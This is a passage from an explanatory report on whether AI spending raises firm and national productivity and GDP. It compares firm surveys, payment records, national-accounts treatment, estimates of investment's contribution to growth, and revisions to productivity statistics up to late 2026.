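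A delay is plausible, but the 2026 figure is weak evidence for it because it is a forecast by the same executives. Executives who overestimate what AI has done for output probably also overestimate next year's revenue. The gap would also appear if staff saved time but the firm never turned it into sales. Telling these explanations apart will require revenue figures for 2026 and later.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. *Firm Data on AI* surveyed American executives in the same season, and they put the gain over three years at less than 0.3%, about half of what the finance chiefs' answers imply for one year.

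Both surveys measure sales per employee, which doesn't subtract what a firm spends on AI. When the translation agency's extra sales just covered its $100,000 of tokens, its sales per employee rose by 5% but its value added per hour stayed the same. For most firms in 2025, AI spending was too small to distort this measure much, though the distortion will increase as spending grows. The median firm in the finance survey had $46 million of revenue and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026.

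### Spending compared with adoption

Most firm studies record only whether a firm uses AI, so a firm with one subscription counts the same as one that spends millions. Babina warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that different measures of AI capture different things and can lead to different conclusions. The few studies that record dollars spent are the most relevant for judging how spending relates to productivity.

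In the *Internet Appendix* to their finance survey, Baslandze and colleagues find that firms that invested in AI in 2025 had an implied productivity gain 1.0 percentage point higher than firms that didn't. Among the firms that invested, spending ten times as much was associated with a gain only about 0.2 points higher, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For 2026, executives expected a much stronger link, with a gain about 0.9 points higher for ten times the spending.

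Suppose the median firm, with $46 million of revenue, raises its AI budget from $35,000 to $350,000. If the link is causal, the 2025 estimate implies roughly $100,000 of extra revenue from the same staff, much less than the extra $315,000 of spending. The 2026 forecast implies roughly $420,000, which would cover the extra spending only if the added sales cost little else to produce. These figures are rough because firms answered by choosing between ranges and the published estimates have only one significant digit. They fit the pattern among engineers, whose output also rises much more slowly than their token use.

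The selection problem remains, because a firm with a good year may have more to spend on AI. The survey also does not establish that the first dollars spent on AI cause the 1.0-point difference, since executives who believe in AI are more likely both to buy it and to credit it with results.

### Heavy spenders that hire more people

Kharazian and colleagues observe AI payments directly, so they don't rely on anyone's memory of what a firm spent. They count a firm as an adopter once it pays AI companies at least $100 a month for three months in a row. They group adopters by monthly AI spending per employee over those three months. Heavy adopters, the top third, averaged $33.67 per employee a month, and the rest averaged $2.78.

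Over the two years after adoption, heavy adopters' headcount was on average 10.2% higher than that of firms that would later adopt just as heavily (95% confidence interval about 5.5% to 15%). Their entry-level headcount rose by 12.0%. Light adopters showed no significant change in either.

Headcount is an input to production, so growth in headcount is not growth in productivity. If a firm employs 10% more people, its labour productivity rises only if its output grows by more than 10%. The study has no figures for sales or value added, so labour productivity at the heavy adopters could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

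Start-ups often hire with investors' money, well before they have much revenue. A start-up that raises $10 million may buy coding agents and recruit engineers in the same quarter. Comparing it with start-ups that have yet to raise money would make the agents appear to cause the hiring, though the funding paid for both. Kharazian and colleagues found signs of this kind of problem. In three of the 11 earlier months they tested, heavy adopters' headcount already differed significantly from that of later adopters. Chance alone would typically produce one such month or none.

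The size of the result is another reason for doubt. Heavy adopters had about 27 employees on average, so they were initially paying about $900 a month for AI. Eighteen months after adoption, their headcount was about 32% higher than the comparison firms', a difference of roughly eight or nine people. Spending rose after the first three months, but such a small purchase is unlikely to have caused so much hiring on its own. More likely, the firms that spent heavily on AI were already about to expand.

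The effect was also statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. In *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Ramp advises business owners who tried AI and saw no gain to "keep at it". The study doesn't support that advice, since it can't show that firms outside the information sector would gain by persisting. It is better evidence against the claim that firms spending heavily on AI are already cutting staff.

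*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), which also uses Ramp's records, found that firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers adopted more AI after the release of ChatGPT and cut their spending on freelancers. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI. If such a firm produced as much as before, with the same sales and staff, its value added rose by about 97 cents for each dollar cut. Surveys that measure sales per employee would not detect this gain. But the payment records don't include output, so some of the freelancers' work may have stopped without AI replacing it.

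### Company accounts and official registers

Studies that use company accounts and government registers don't rely on executives' impressions, but they measure AI adoption rather than spending. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), by researchers at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, uses survey answers matched to the accounts of more than 12,000 European and American firms. It reports that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, the largest gain of any study here, with no change in employment.

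The researchers tried to deal with selection as follows:

1. They matched each European firm to American firms of similar size, sector and investment, among other characteristics.
2. They used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI to predict whether the European firm would.
3. They compared the productivity of European firms with high and low predicted adoption.

If predicted and actual adoption are both ten percentage points higher in one group than in another, and productivity is 0.4% higher, the implied effect of adopting AI on productivity is 0.4% ÷ 0.10, or 4%.

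The advantage of this method is that how well a European firm is managed can't affect how many American firms use AI. However, American firms may adopt AI fastest in industries where productivity is rising for other reasons, such as growing demand for online services. If those reasons also apply in Europe, the 4% estimate includes their effect as well as AI's. It is therefore better evidence than a simple comparison of users and non-users, but not as good as an experiment.

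The researchers attribute the 4% gain to workers having more capital to work with. If that is right, total factor productivity rose by less than 4%, because the firms paid for the extra capital. Medium and large firms gained the most. According to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, 45% of large firms used AI, compared with 24% of small ones.

*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, makes a simpler comparison and finds no statistically significant difference in productivity between firms that use AI and firms that do not. It draws on a survey of around 6,000 firms, conducted for the European Central Bank in December 2025. About 70% of the firms used AI, but only 7% said they used it significantly. The researchers inferred productivity from reported changes in turnover and employment. In technology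 and research firms, AI users were more likely to report higher productivity, even when they used little AI.

Denmark has the most detailed records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to monthly records of their pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations, including software development, accounting and teaching. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Employment was also no different at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

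The study didn't measure productivity, although many people cite this result as evidence that AI hasn't raised it. Its accounts data end in 2022, so they don't show how firms' revenue changed after ChatGPT's release. A firm could have become more productive and kept the gain as profit, or passed it on to customers. Because the survey took place in late 2024, it covers chatbots from before coding agents spread rapidly.

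The Danish records also help check claims about AI that rest on workers' occupations. Employment of young workers fell in occupations exposed to AI, as it has in America. But firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the fall, so attributing it to AI from occupation alone would have been a mistake.

### What has reached profits

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit. That share was flat even though spending on AI had risen sharply. The share includes companies where the effect was small, so it could stay flat while the gains at those companies grew. In *Firm Data on AI*, 11% of executives reported any effect on productivity. McKinsey's respondents are heavier users of AI than firms in general, with 88% of their organisations using it in 2025, so the two surveys may not conflict.

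The investment firm Apollo found that seven big technology companies widened their lead in revenue per employee over the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 between 2019 and 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech is cashing in on AI*. Most of the 493 have yet to show comparable gains in productivity or profit margins. This is weak evidence about whether using AI makes firms more productive, because the technology companies sell AI and the equipment that runs it. When a bank buys tokens, it raises revenue per employee at the seller. The comparison also begins three years before ChatGPT, and few firms of any kind could have matched the technology companies' growth.

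Profits can also stay flat when AI is useful. In the "hours saved" case, the translation agency's savings on wages only covered its token bill.

### From saved hours to the firm's results

Controlled trials often find that AI saves a good deal of time on particular tasks. These findings are compatible with executives reporting no effect, as the translation agency shows. Its staff work 16,000 hours a year and spend 40% of that time, or 6,400 hours, on drafting. AI halves the drafting time, which saves 3,200 hours, but staff spend 800 hours checking the AI's drafts. The net saving is 2,400 hours, or 15% of the total.

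If the agency could sell everything its staff could now produce, it would sell about 18% more translations. Its labour productivity would rise by about 16%, after deducting the $100,000 it spends on AI. But a senior reviewer must approve every translation, and the reviewers have time for only 5% more work. Sales therefore rise by only 5%, or $100,000, which just covers the cost of AI. Value added and hours paid are the same as before, so labour productivity hasn't changed, even though staff can truthfully report that AI saves 15% of their time.

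About 1,700 of the freed hours are left over. Staff might use them to polish documents that clients were already happy with. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks at work. That suggests few of them sat idle, but it doesn't show that anybody would pay for the extra tasks. AI creates some of the new work, such as reviewing its output or writing rules for its use. About 8% of users had taken on new tasks that AI created, rising to 17% where employers promoted chatbots.

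Competition can erase the remaining revenue gain. If rival agencies also buy AI and prices fall by 5%, our agency's sales drop to $1,995,000, slightly less than before it bought AI, although it now delivers 5% more translations. Its clients save $105,000, which appears in the agency's accounts only as lost revenue. Surveys try to avoid this problem by asking about volumes. The question in *Firm Data on AI*, reproduced in a Bank of England presentation, asks about "the volume of sales per employee". But an executive who watches revenue may still let falling prices affect the answer.

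There is little sign yet that AI is pushing prices down. Ferrando and colleagues found that firms making significant use of AI expected to raise their prices over the next year by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users. These firms may be improving their products or passing on the cost of the AI. There is stronger evidence for bottlenecks, notably the slower code review at the 718 software firms.

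Firms usually have to reorganise to remove a bottleneck. The agency could train more reviewers, or let experienced translators approve routine work. Humlum told Fortune (2025) that factories took a couple of decades to see that electricity let them use assembly lines instead of running everything from a central steam engine. In the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained staff, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Those employers may already have been better managed, so training may not have caused the whole difference from other workplaces.

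### How far the studies agree

| Study | What it records about AI | Latest data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baslandze and colleagues | Spending, as executives report it | January 2026 | Investing firms 1.0 point ahead in 2025; little extra from spending more |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Payments | February 2026 | Headcount up 10.2% at heavy adopters; productivity not measured |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Adoption | January 2026 | Productivity up 0.29% over three years |
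| Ferrando and colleagues | Adoption and how intensive it is | December 2025 | No average difference in productivity |
| *AI adoption, productivity and employment* | Adoption | Published January 2026 | Labour productivity up 4% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers' use and employers' policies | December 2024 | No effect on pay, hours or employment |

The estimates differ partly because the 0.29% includes firms without AI, while the 4% is the effect on a firm that adopts it. But even among users alone, *Firm Data on AI* gives about 0.4%, a tenth of the European estimate. Executives may overlook gains that appear in company accounts, and the European estimate may include growth that had other causes. Both probably contribute to the gap, and the true average for adopters up to 2025 could lie anywhere between 0.4% and 4%.

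The studies agree more on where the gains are largest. Baslandze and colleagues find the largest gains in finance and skilled services, Ferrando and colleagues find them in technology and research, and Yotzov and colleagues find them in Britain's information and professional services. None of the studies finds large job losses at the firms that adopted AI.

None of these studies compares a firm's AI payments with its value added, the comparison that would best show whether spending more makes a firm more productive. Their data also end just before most of the spending began. Anthropic's revenue in the second and third quarters of 2026 was about six times its revenue for the whole of 2025. The effect could therefore be substantial now even if studies found little or none by January 2026. The finance chiefs' forecast that the implied gain would triple in 2026 is still untested.

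## How AI spending enters gross domestic product

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up what final buyers spend:

GDP = household consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

GDP equals the sum of the value added by every producer in the country. Most business spending on AI buys an intermediate input, not a final product, so AI revenue can rise a lot without changing GDP.

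### A law firm's $100 of inference

Suppose a law firm sells households $1,000 of advice and pays $100 for a legal database. It then starts paying an AI company $100 for inference. For simplicity, assume the database and AI companies buy nothing from anyone else and all three firms are in the same country.

| | Before AI | AI, nothing else changes | AI replaces the database | AI, and the firm sells more |
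|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households pay the law firm | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,150 |
| Law firm's value added | $900 | $800 | $900 | $950 |
| Database company's value added | $100 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| AI company's value added | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| GDP | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,150 |

In the second column, the AI company's value added rises by $100 and the law firm's falls by $100. GDP rises only in the last column, where households buy more advice. If the clients were businesses, the extra advice would be an intermediate input, and GDP would rise only if the clients produced more for final buyers. If the AI company were abroad, the law firm's $100 purchase would be an import, and GDP in the second column would fall to $900.

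Adding AI revenue to GDP would therefore count the same $100 twice, since the law firm's fees already include it. As with the translation agency, AI revenue also doesn't measure the productivity gain, because it is $100 in all three AI columns.

### Households, free users and models

The accounts treat other kinds of AI spending quite differently.

| Spending | How the accounts classify it | Direct effect on GDP |
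|---|---|---|
| A law firm's $100 of inference | Intermediate input | None |
| A household's $20 subscription | Household consumption | +$20 |
| A foreign customer's $100 of inference | Export | +$100 |
| Free use of a chatbot | No household consumption | None |
| $100 of building work on a data centre | Investment | +$100 |
| $100 of imported chips for the data centre | Investment of $100, imports of $100 | None |
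| $100 of researchers' pay to develop a model | Investment in intangible capital | +$100 |

These are direct effects only. A household that cancels a $20 video service to pay for a chatbot leaves total consumption unchanged.

*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) points out that the national accounts don't count free AI as household consumption. Serving free users costs money, but this spending doesn't raise GDP. If an AI company uses $5 of electricity to answer free questions, its value added falls by $5 and the power company's rises by $5. When advertisers pay for the service, their payments are intermediate inputs.

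Model development counts as investment because the 2008 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics, began treating research and development that way. Developers rarely sell the model itself, so statisticians generally value it at what it cost to make. Two models that cost the same therefore add the same amount to GDP, even if one is excellent and nobody wants the other.

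Under the same rule, some tokens that businesses buy count directly in GDP. If a bank's engineers use $100 of tokens to write software that the bank will keep for years, those tokens are part of the cost of an investment and in principle raise GDP by $100. Tokens that an engineer wastes on the project to climb a leaderboard count just as much. The rule can also make progress look like a fall in investment. If AI lets the bank build a program for $20,000 that used to cost $100,000, recorded investment falls by $80,000 unless statisticians also record an 80% fall in the price of software. Coyle and Poquiz raise the same problem for advertisements, designs and films that AI can produce at almost no cost.

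### Growth before anyone uses the data centre

A new data centre adds to GDP during construction, and that contribution still counts if the centre is never used. GDP is also a gross measure, so it doesn't subtract the wear and ageing of equipment. A dollar spent on chips that are obsolete in five years counts as much in the year of purchase as a dollar spent on a bridge that lasts a century.

Some of this investment may replace other investment. Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an August 2026 article for the bank ING, notes that American business investment outside technology fell year on year for six straight quarters through the first quarter of 2026. He thinks technology spending crowded it out. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says it crowded out housing too, though Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4%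 pace in third quarter*, attributes the weakness in housing to high mortgage rates. To the extent that AI displaced other projects, subtracting AI investment from growth understates how much the economy would have grown without it.

### How much AI investment has added to American growth

The US accounts have no line for AI, so economists pick the categories that contain most of it and work out how much each added to growth:

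contribution to growth ≈ the category's share of GDP × its growth rate after inflation

A category that makes up 1.5% of GDP and grows by 20% adds 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth. The GDP formula subtracts imports because the investment figure already includes imported chips. The subtraction only cancels that amount, so imports don't make the economy smaller.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Some imported computers go to households, so the economists scale down the trade figures using the share of capital goods in trade.

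In the last quarter of 2025, the AI categories added 0.75 percentage points to annualised GDP growth before imports, but imports subtracted 0.61 points, leaving 0.14, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, they added a net 0.73 points, about a third of the economy's 2.1% growth, after imports subtracted 0.45.

Timing may explain part of that jump. An imported chip that arrives in December can sit in a warehouse until March. GDP counts it as an addition to inventories in December, which offsets the subtraction for the import. The Federal Reserve estimate leaves out inventories, so it would show a drag in December and a boost in March.

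| Estimate | Period | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |
| Joseph Politano, economic analyst | 2025 | | 0.2 points of 2.2% growth |
| Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | 2025 | | "basically zero" |

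Hatzius's remark comes from TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* and Politano's figure from Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*. At the other extreme, Knightley cites the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that technology investment accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, a figure that doesn't subtract imports.

Shares of growth are also easy to misread, because they rise when the rest of the economy is weak. The economy grew at an annual rate of just 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. AI's 0.14 points would be about 70% of that growth. In the following quarter, AI added five times as much, but its share was half as large.

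### The dispute over imports

All the estimates in this debate subtract imports, but they differ in which imports they subtract and which investment they subtract them from. Computer hardware makes up only about half of America's AI-related imports, according to research cited by Axios. The rest includes networking gear, electrical equipment and cooling systems. An estimate that subtracts only computers and parts can therefore be too high, although Soto and colleagues also exclude communication equipment from the investment they count.

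Software matters at least as much. Knightley counts all software investment, as do Soto and colleagues, though it involves few imported goods and was growing long before ChatGPT. Knightley agrees that this probably overstates AI's contribution, but he would lower his estimate only slightly, to about a third of growth. He assumes, with no way to check, that most of the recent increase is due to AI.

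Data centres alone make it hard to believe that AI spending adds exactly zero to GDP. Computing components, mostly from abroad, make up as much as three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware. At that share, even if every component were imported, every $100 spent on a data centre would still add $25 to GDP through construction and other local work. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* also argues that the zero estimate is incomplete, though it concedes that this estimate is perhaps the consensus among sophisticated observers.

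AI investment probably added at most a few tenths of a percentage point to GDP growth in 2025, and rather more in the first half of 2026. These estimates predate the third quarter of 2026, when growth reached 4.3%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles America's GDP, first estimated growth at 3.4%, and its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the revision mainly to investment and consumer spending. In the first estimate, investment in information-processing equipment was growing at an annual rate of 37.4%. Imports also rose, and the economist James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), called AI's net contribution "more modest" than the investment figures suggest.

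None of these estimates includes the extra spending by people whose shares have risen, which Knightley puts at about $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites a study that attributes about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025 to rising wealth, which would add about two thirds of a percentage point to GDP growth. AI is only one reason shares rose, and this effect would reverse if they fell. The effect also depends on what investors expect from AI, so it can raise GDP before AI has made anyone more productive.

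### How a wrong price index hides or invents output

National statisticians also use a price index, or deflator, to convert spending into quantities. They will underestimate real output if the index misses an improvement in AI, and overestimate it if the index exaggerates the improvement. The effect of these errors on GDP depends on who buys the AI.

Suppose the law firm spends $100 on inference in each of two years, and a dollar buys twice as much in the second year. If the price index misses this, the AI company's real output stays at $100. If the index captures it, the AI company's real output rises to $200, but the law firm's real inputs rise by the same $100, so its real value added falls from $800 to $700. GDP is $1,000 either way, so the wrong index only makes the AI company look less productive than it is and the law firm look more productive than it is.

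Errors in adjusting prices for quality affect real GDP when a household buys a $20 AI subscription. If the service becomes twice as good at the same price and the price index doesn't reflect the improvement, measured real consumption stays at $20 when it should be $40. If the model's benchmark scores double but it is no more useful to the household, a price index based on those scores overstates real output by $20.

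Measured output also depends on how statisticians adjust for the price of the law firm's own work. If AI lets the firm charge $500 for a contract that used to be $1,000, real output should stay the same, because the client gets the same contract. But if the price index is based on lawyers' hourly rates, which haven't changed, statisticians will record half as much legal work. Coyle and Poquiz warn that statistics are likely to understate real output in industries using AI for reasons like this. A correct index wouldn't help where a chatbot replaces a paid service, such as a visit to a clinic, because there is no longer a sale to record.

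Imports also need a deflator. Suppose a company imports the same servers as last year, but they now cost $125 instead of $100. Real investment and real imports should both stay at $100. An analyst who adjusts imports but not investment for the price rise subtracts $100 from $125 and overstates output by $25. Knightley had to choose his own price index for technology imports, and if it rises faster than the one used for the official investment figures, his 36% is too high.

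### "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey propose setting AI apart from the rest of the economy. They imagine moving all data centres and AI laboratories to an island that buys electricity and human labour from the mainland and sells it AI services. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it buys from the mainland. Developing a model counts as investment, as it does in the ordinary accounts. The island also buys its chips from the mainland, which adds equally to its investment and its imports and so has no net effect on its GDP.

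| AI GDP in 2025 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing used for training and research | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Minus data-centre staff | −0.4 |
| Minus electricity | −11.9 |
| Minus staff who build and run AI services | −11.0 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The total is about the size of the American passenger airlines' revenue, or roughly 0.8% of US GDP. It was $41.9 billion in 2023.

The $164.4 billion for AI services is Korinek and McKelvey's $109.6 billion estimate of inference computing, multiplied by 1.5 to allow for the sellers' margin. Anthropic recognised less than $5 billion of revenue that year. Much of the $164.4 billion must be AI that companies gave away or ran inside their own products, and some of it may be error. Including free use is one of the method's advantages.

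After adjusting for quality with the price index described earlier, Korinek and McKelvey find that AI GDP grew about 27-fold in 2024 and again in 2025. In 2023 dollars, it rose from $41.9 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025, about as much as the whole American economy produces. The 2025 figure values that year's AI output at the prices of 2023, when buyers would have wanted only a tiny fraction of it. It can't measure what AI was worth to people, because nobody would trade the rest of the economy for the AI services of 2025.

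They also estimate that ordinary GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all these quality gains had passed straight into final output. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of prices, as a rough calculation for 2024 shows. AI services were worth about 0.1% of GDP in 2023, and their quantity rose 39-fold. The increase is worth 3.8% of GDP at 2023 prices, but only about 0.2% at 2024 prices, because AI had become far cheaper. A Fisher index averages the two and gives about 2%. The same ambiguity arises in applying Hulten's theorem when the price of AI changes a lot.

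Korinek and McKelvey call their figures an upper bound, and the true effect was probably far smaller. For the gains to carry over fully into output, a law firm whose AI became 16 times cheaper for the same performance would have to turn all of that improvement into more or better advice. They don't claim that mismeasured AI has had a material effect on headline growth so far. They accept earlier research on the internet and computer chips, which found real errors in the statistics but none large enough to explain the slowdown in productivity.

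### The case for a separate account

Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI may differ from better chips and free websites, which raised output only as far as people had time to use them, because AI may replace the people. If it does, the AI sector's output could start to raise GDP quite suddenly, and governments would want to already be tracking it. A finance ministry also needs to know the sector's size to estimate how much revenue a tax on AI services would raise.

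They would like their figures used in a satellite account, a set of tables that regroups the national accounts around one subject without changing GDP. This would be useful because AI is scattered across many parts of the accounts. *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (2026), New Space Economy's summary of three BEA papers, lists software, research, semiconductors, data services and intermediate inputs among them.

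Treating AI as a country of its own is harder to defend, because people own the data centres and the models, and the income from them goes to shareholders and staff in the rest of the economy. The approach makes sense mainly if AI is becoming a producer in its own right, and Korinek and McKelvey propose it as a way to think about that future. A satellite account doesn't need to treat AI as a country. It could report spending, computing capacity and value added in current dollars, and leave the quality adjustment as a separate experiment until somebody can show that benchmark scores track usefulness.

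### What statistical agencies have done

BEA already has a model for measuring the AI economy in its digital economy satellite account, which covers the years up to 2022. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) identifies the main difficulties as deciding what counts as AI production and finding data on it. In June, BEA (2026) promised experimental statistics within the year on the size of the American AI economy, covering data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. It has since released them as statistics on the "SI economy", because a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

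The 2025 revision of the international rules, the System of National Accounts, makes AI a distinct type of software and treats data as an asset. When countries adopt the change on data, GDP will include firms' investment in data they collect for their own use, which earlier accounts left out. The change would raise the level of GDP without anyone producing more than before, so comparisons over time will need figures that use the new definition throughout. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) provides experimental estimates of investment in data for the United States back to 1997.

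Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a quicker approach, an index of how intensively each industry and region uses AI, built from official surveys and AI companies' usage records. The index would still need spending data to show what the law firm bought. Coyle and Poquiz note that British surveys ask whether firms have adopted AI but not how much they spend on it, and that one of the main surveys runs only every three years. With spending figures, statisticians could trace AI purchases from industry to industry. Coyle and Poquiz warn that even then the tables might miss how work had changed. Similar tables for the Industrial Revolution would have shown industry using more steam engines and producing more cotton, but not that work had moved into factories.

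## Whether AI shows up in national productivity

American labour productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly growth is erratic, and growth over the full year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

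That is faster than the 1.5% annual average from 2007 to 2019, but it only matches the average since 1947. It also matches the average from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). AI spending multiplied during the latest year, but productivity grew no faster than its average since the end of 2019, about three years before ChatGPT was released.

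The 3.6% estimate of productivity growth will probably be revised up. Three weeks after the Bureau published it, BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth for the same quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. Nonfarm businesses produce about 76% of GDP. If the whole revision comes from their output and their hours stay the same, their output grew about 1.2 points faster than first estimated (0.9 ÷ 0.76). That would put productivity growth at about 4.8% for the quarter and 2.4% for the year. A separate estimate of the economy's growth, based on incomes, was 4.4%, so the 4.3% is believable.

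Software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new price data, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). A change in a price index can therefore raise measured productivity even if people wrote or bought no more software than statisticians first thought.

The quarterly estimates in ONS's *Labour productivity, UK* (2026) cover the whole economy, while the headline American figure leaves out government, non-profit bodies and farms, so the two are not directly comparable. British productivity has grown by well under 1% a year on average since the 2008 financial crisis. The gap with America opened long before generative AI, so its existence is not evidence of an AI effect.

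### How much the figures change after publication

Statisticians revise each quarter's productivity growth several times as better data on output and hours arrive.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8%, then 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

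The first estimates for 2025 come from The Productivity Institute and CME Group's *US*, a summary of the official release. Quartz (2026) reported the cut to the estimate for the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reversed that cut two months later. The 2.1% figure for the second quarter comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).

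The revision to the fourth quarter of 2025 lowered the annualized growth rate by 1.2 points, which took about 0.3 points off growth over the year. In *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of executives, firms reported an average gain from AI of 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1 points a year, which would be too small to see in the national figures.

A larger effect would be easier to see. The study of European and American company accounts found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. If firms producing 45% of output made the same gain (45% is the share of large European firms that used AI), national productivity would rise by 1.8%, or 0.6 points a year over three years. Growth that far above trend would be clear after a few years, though economists would still have to show that AI caused it.

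### Hours, the business cycle and the mix of industries

Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours worked. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming produced 2.5% more while hours worked rose 0.2%. Firms using AI in place of new staff would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of people looking for work.

Hours worked are also an estimate. The March 2026 productivity release included an annual revision of jobs and hours (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). If a revision lowers estimated hours by 0.5% and output is unchanged, measured productivity rises by about 0.5%.

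The business cycle affects productivity because firms don't adjust their staff to every change in demand. When orders are scarce, the translation agency's staff have less to do in the same paid hours. When orders recover, the same people translate more, and productivity rises without any new technology.

Economists try to remove this effect by estimating how hard firms are working their staff and machines. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, cites an adjusted measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that grew just 0.2% over 2025. He contrasts it with a headline rate of 1.8%, but that is a single quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Business-sector productivity rose 2.5% over the same year, so the adjustment removed more than Frey's comparison suggests. With an adjustment that large, the result also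 depends heavily on how well the bank can estimate effort, which nobody observes directly.

A change in the mix of industries can also raise average output per hour. Suppose 10 of every 100 hours go into software, which produces $150 an hour, and the other 90 go into work that produces $70 an hour. The average is $78. If two hours move into software, the average rises to $79.60, a gain of about 2%, even though no industry has become more productive. Few economies shift that quickly in a year, but smaller shifts can still have effects as large as those executives report from AI.

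### Whether an AI effect is already visible

Alex Imas first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, that AI's gains had not yet reached the national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision, he added that he now saw signs of those gains. He also reported that Harvard economist Jason Furman had come to agree with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford that AI was lifting national productivity.

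In Furman's calculations at the time, productivity did appear to be accelerating. It had grown 2.8% over one year, 2.5% a year over two years and 2.2% a year over six. Its level was 2.2% above what the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020. But the one-year rate has since fallen to 2.1%, or perhaps 2.4% once the Bureau incorporates the new GDP figures, so most of the acceleration has disappeared.

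Furman's own estimate of AI's contribution is also modest. In remarks reported in July by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, he said that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Productivity rose by about 14% over that period, so AI would account for roughly 4% of the growth and other causes for the rest.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that total factor productivity did not drive growth in 2024 and 2025, and that it was falling in the early data for 2026. If he is right, workers produced more per hour because they had more equipment, not because they used it better.

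Mihov spoke before the second-quarter figure rose from 1.4% to 2.1% and before the strong third quarter. Carollo and colleagues also finished most of their analysis in June. The newest data are more consistent with the optimists' view, but the third quarter of 2025 was just as strong, and growth then dropped to 1.6% and 0.8% in the next two quarters. For now, the figures fit either a small AI effect or none. A large effect, of a point a year or more, is hard to reconcile with growth that has stayed at its post-2019 average, unless something else slowed productivity at the same time.

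### The productivity J-curve

The work of adopting AI might have slowed productivity growth. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that when firms take up a technology that changes how they operate, measured productivity first dips and later rises steeply, in the shape of a J. The dip comes from investment that the statistics leave out.

Suppose the translation agency reorganises its work around AI. At the start, it produces $1.6 million of value added a year from 16,000 hours of work. For two years, staff spend a tenth of their time on training, rewriting glossaries and changing how translations get approved. At $100 an hour, that time is worth $160,000 a year. Each year's effort raises value added by $48,000 in every later year. The table excludes the agency's spending on AI.

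| | Measured value added | Measured productivity | Unmeasured investment | Productivity with that investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
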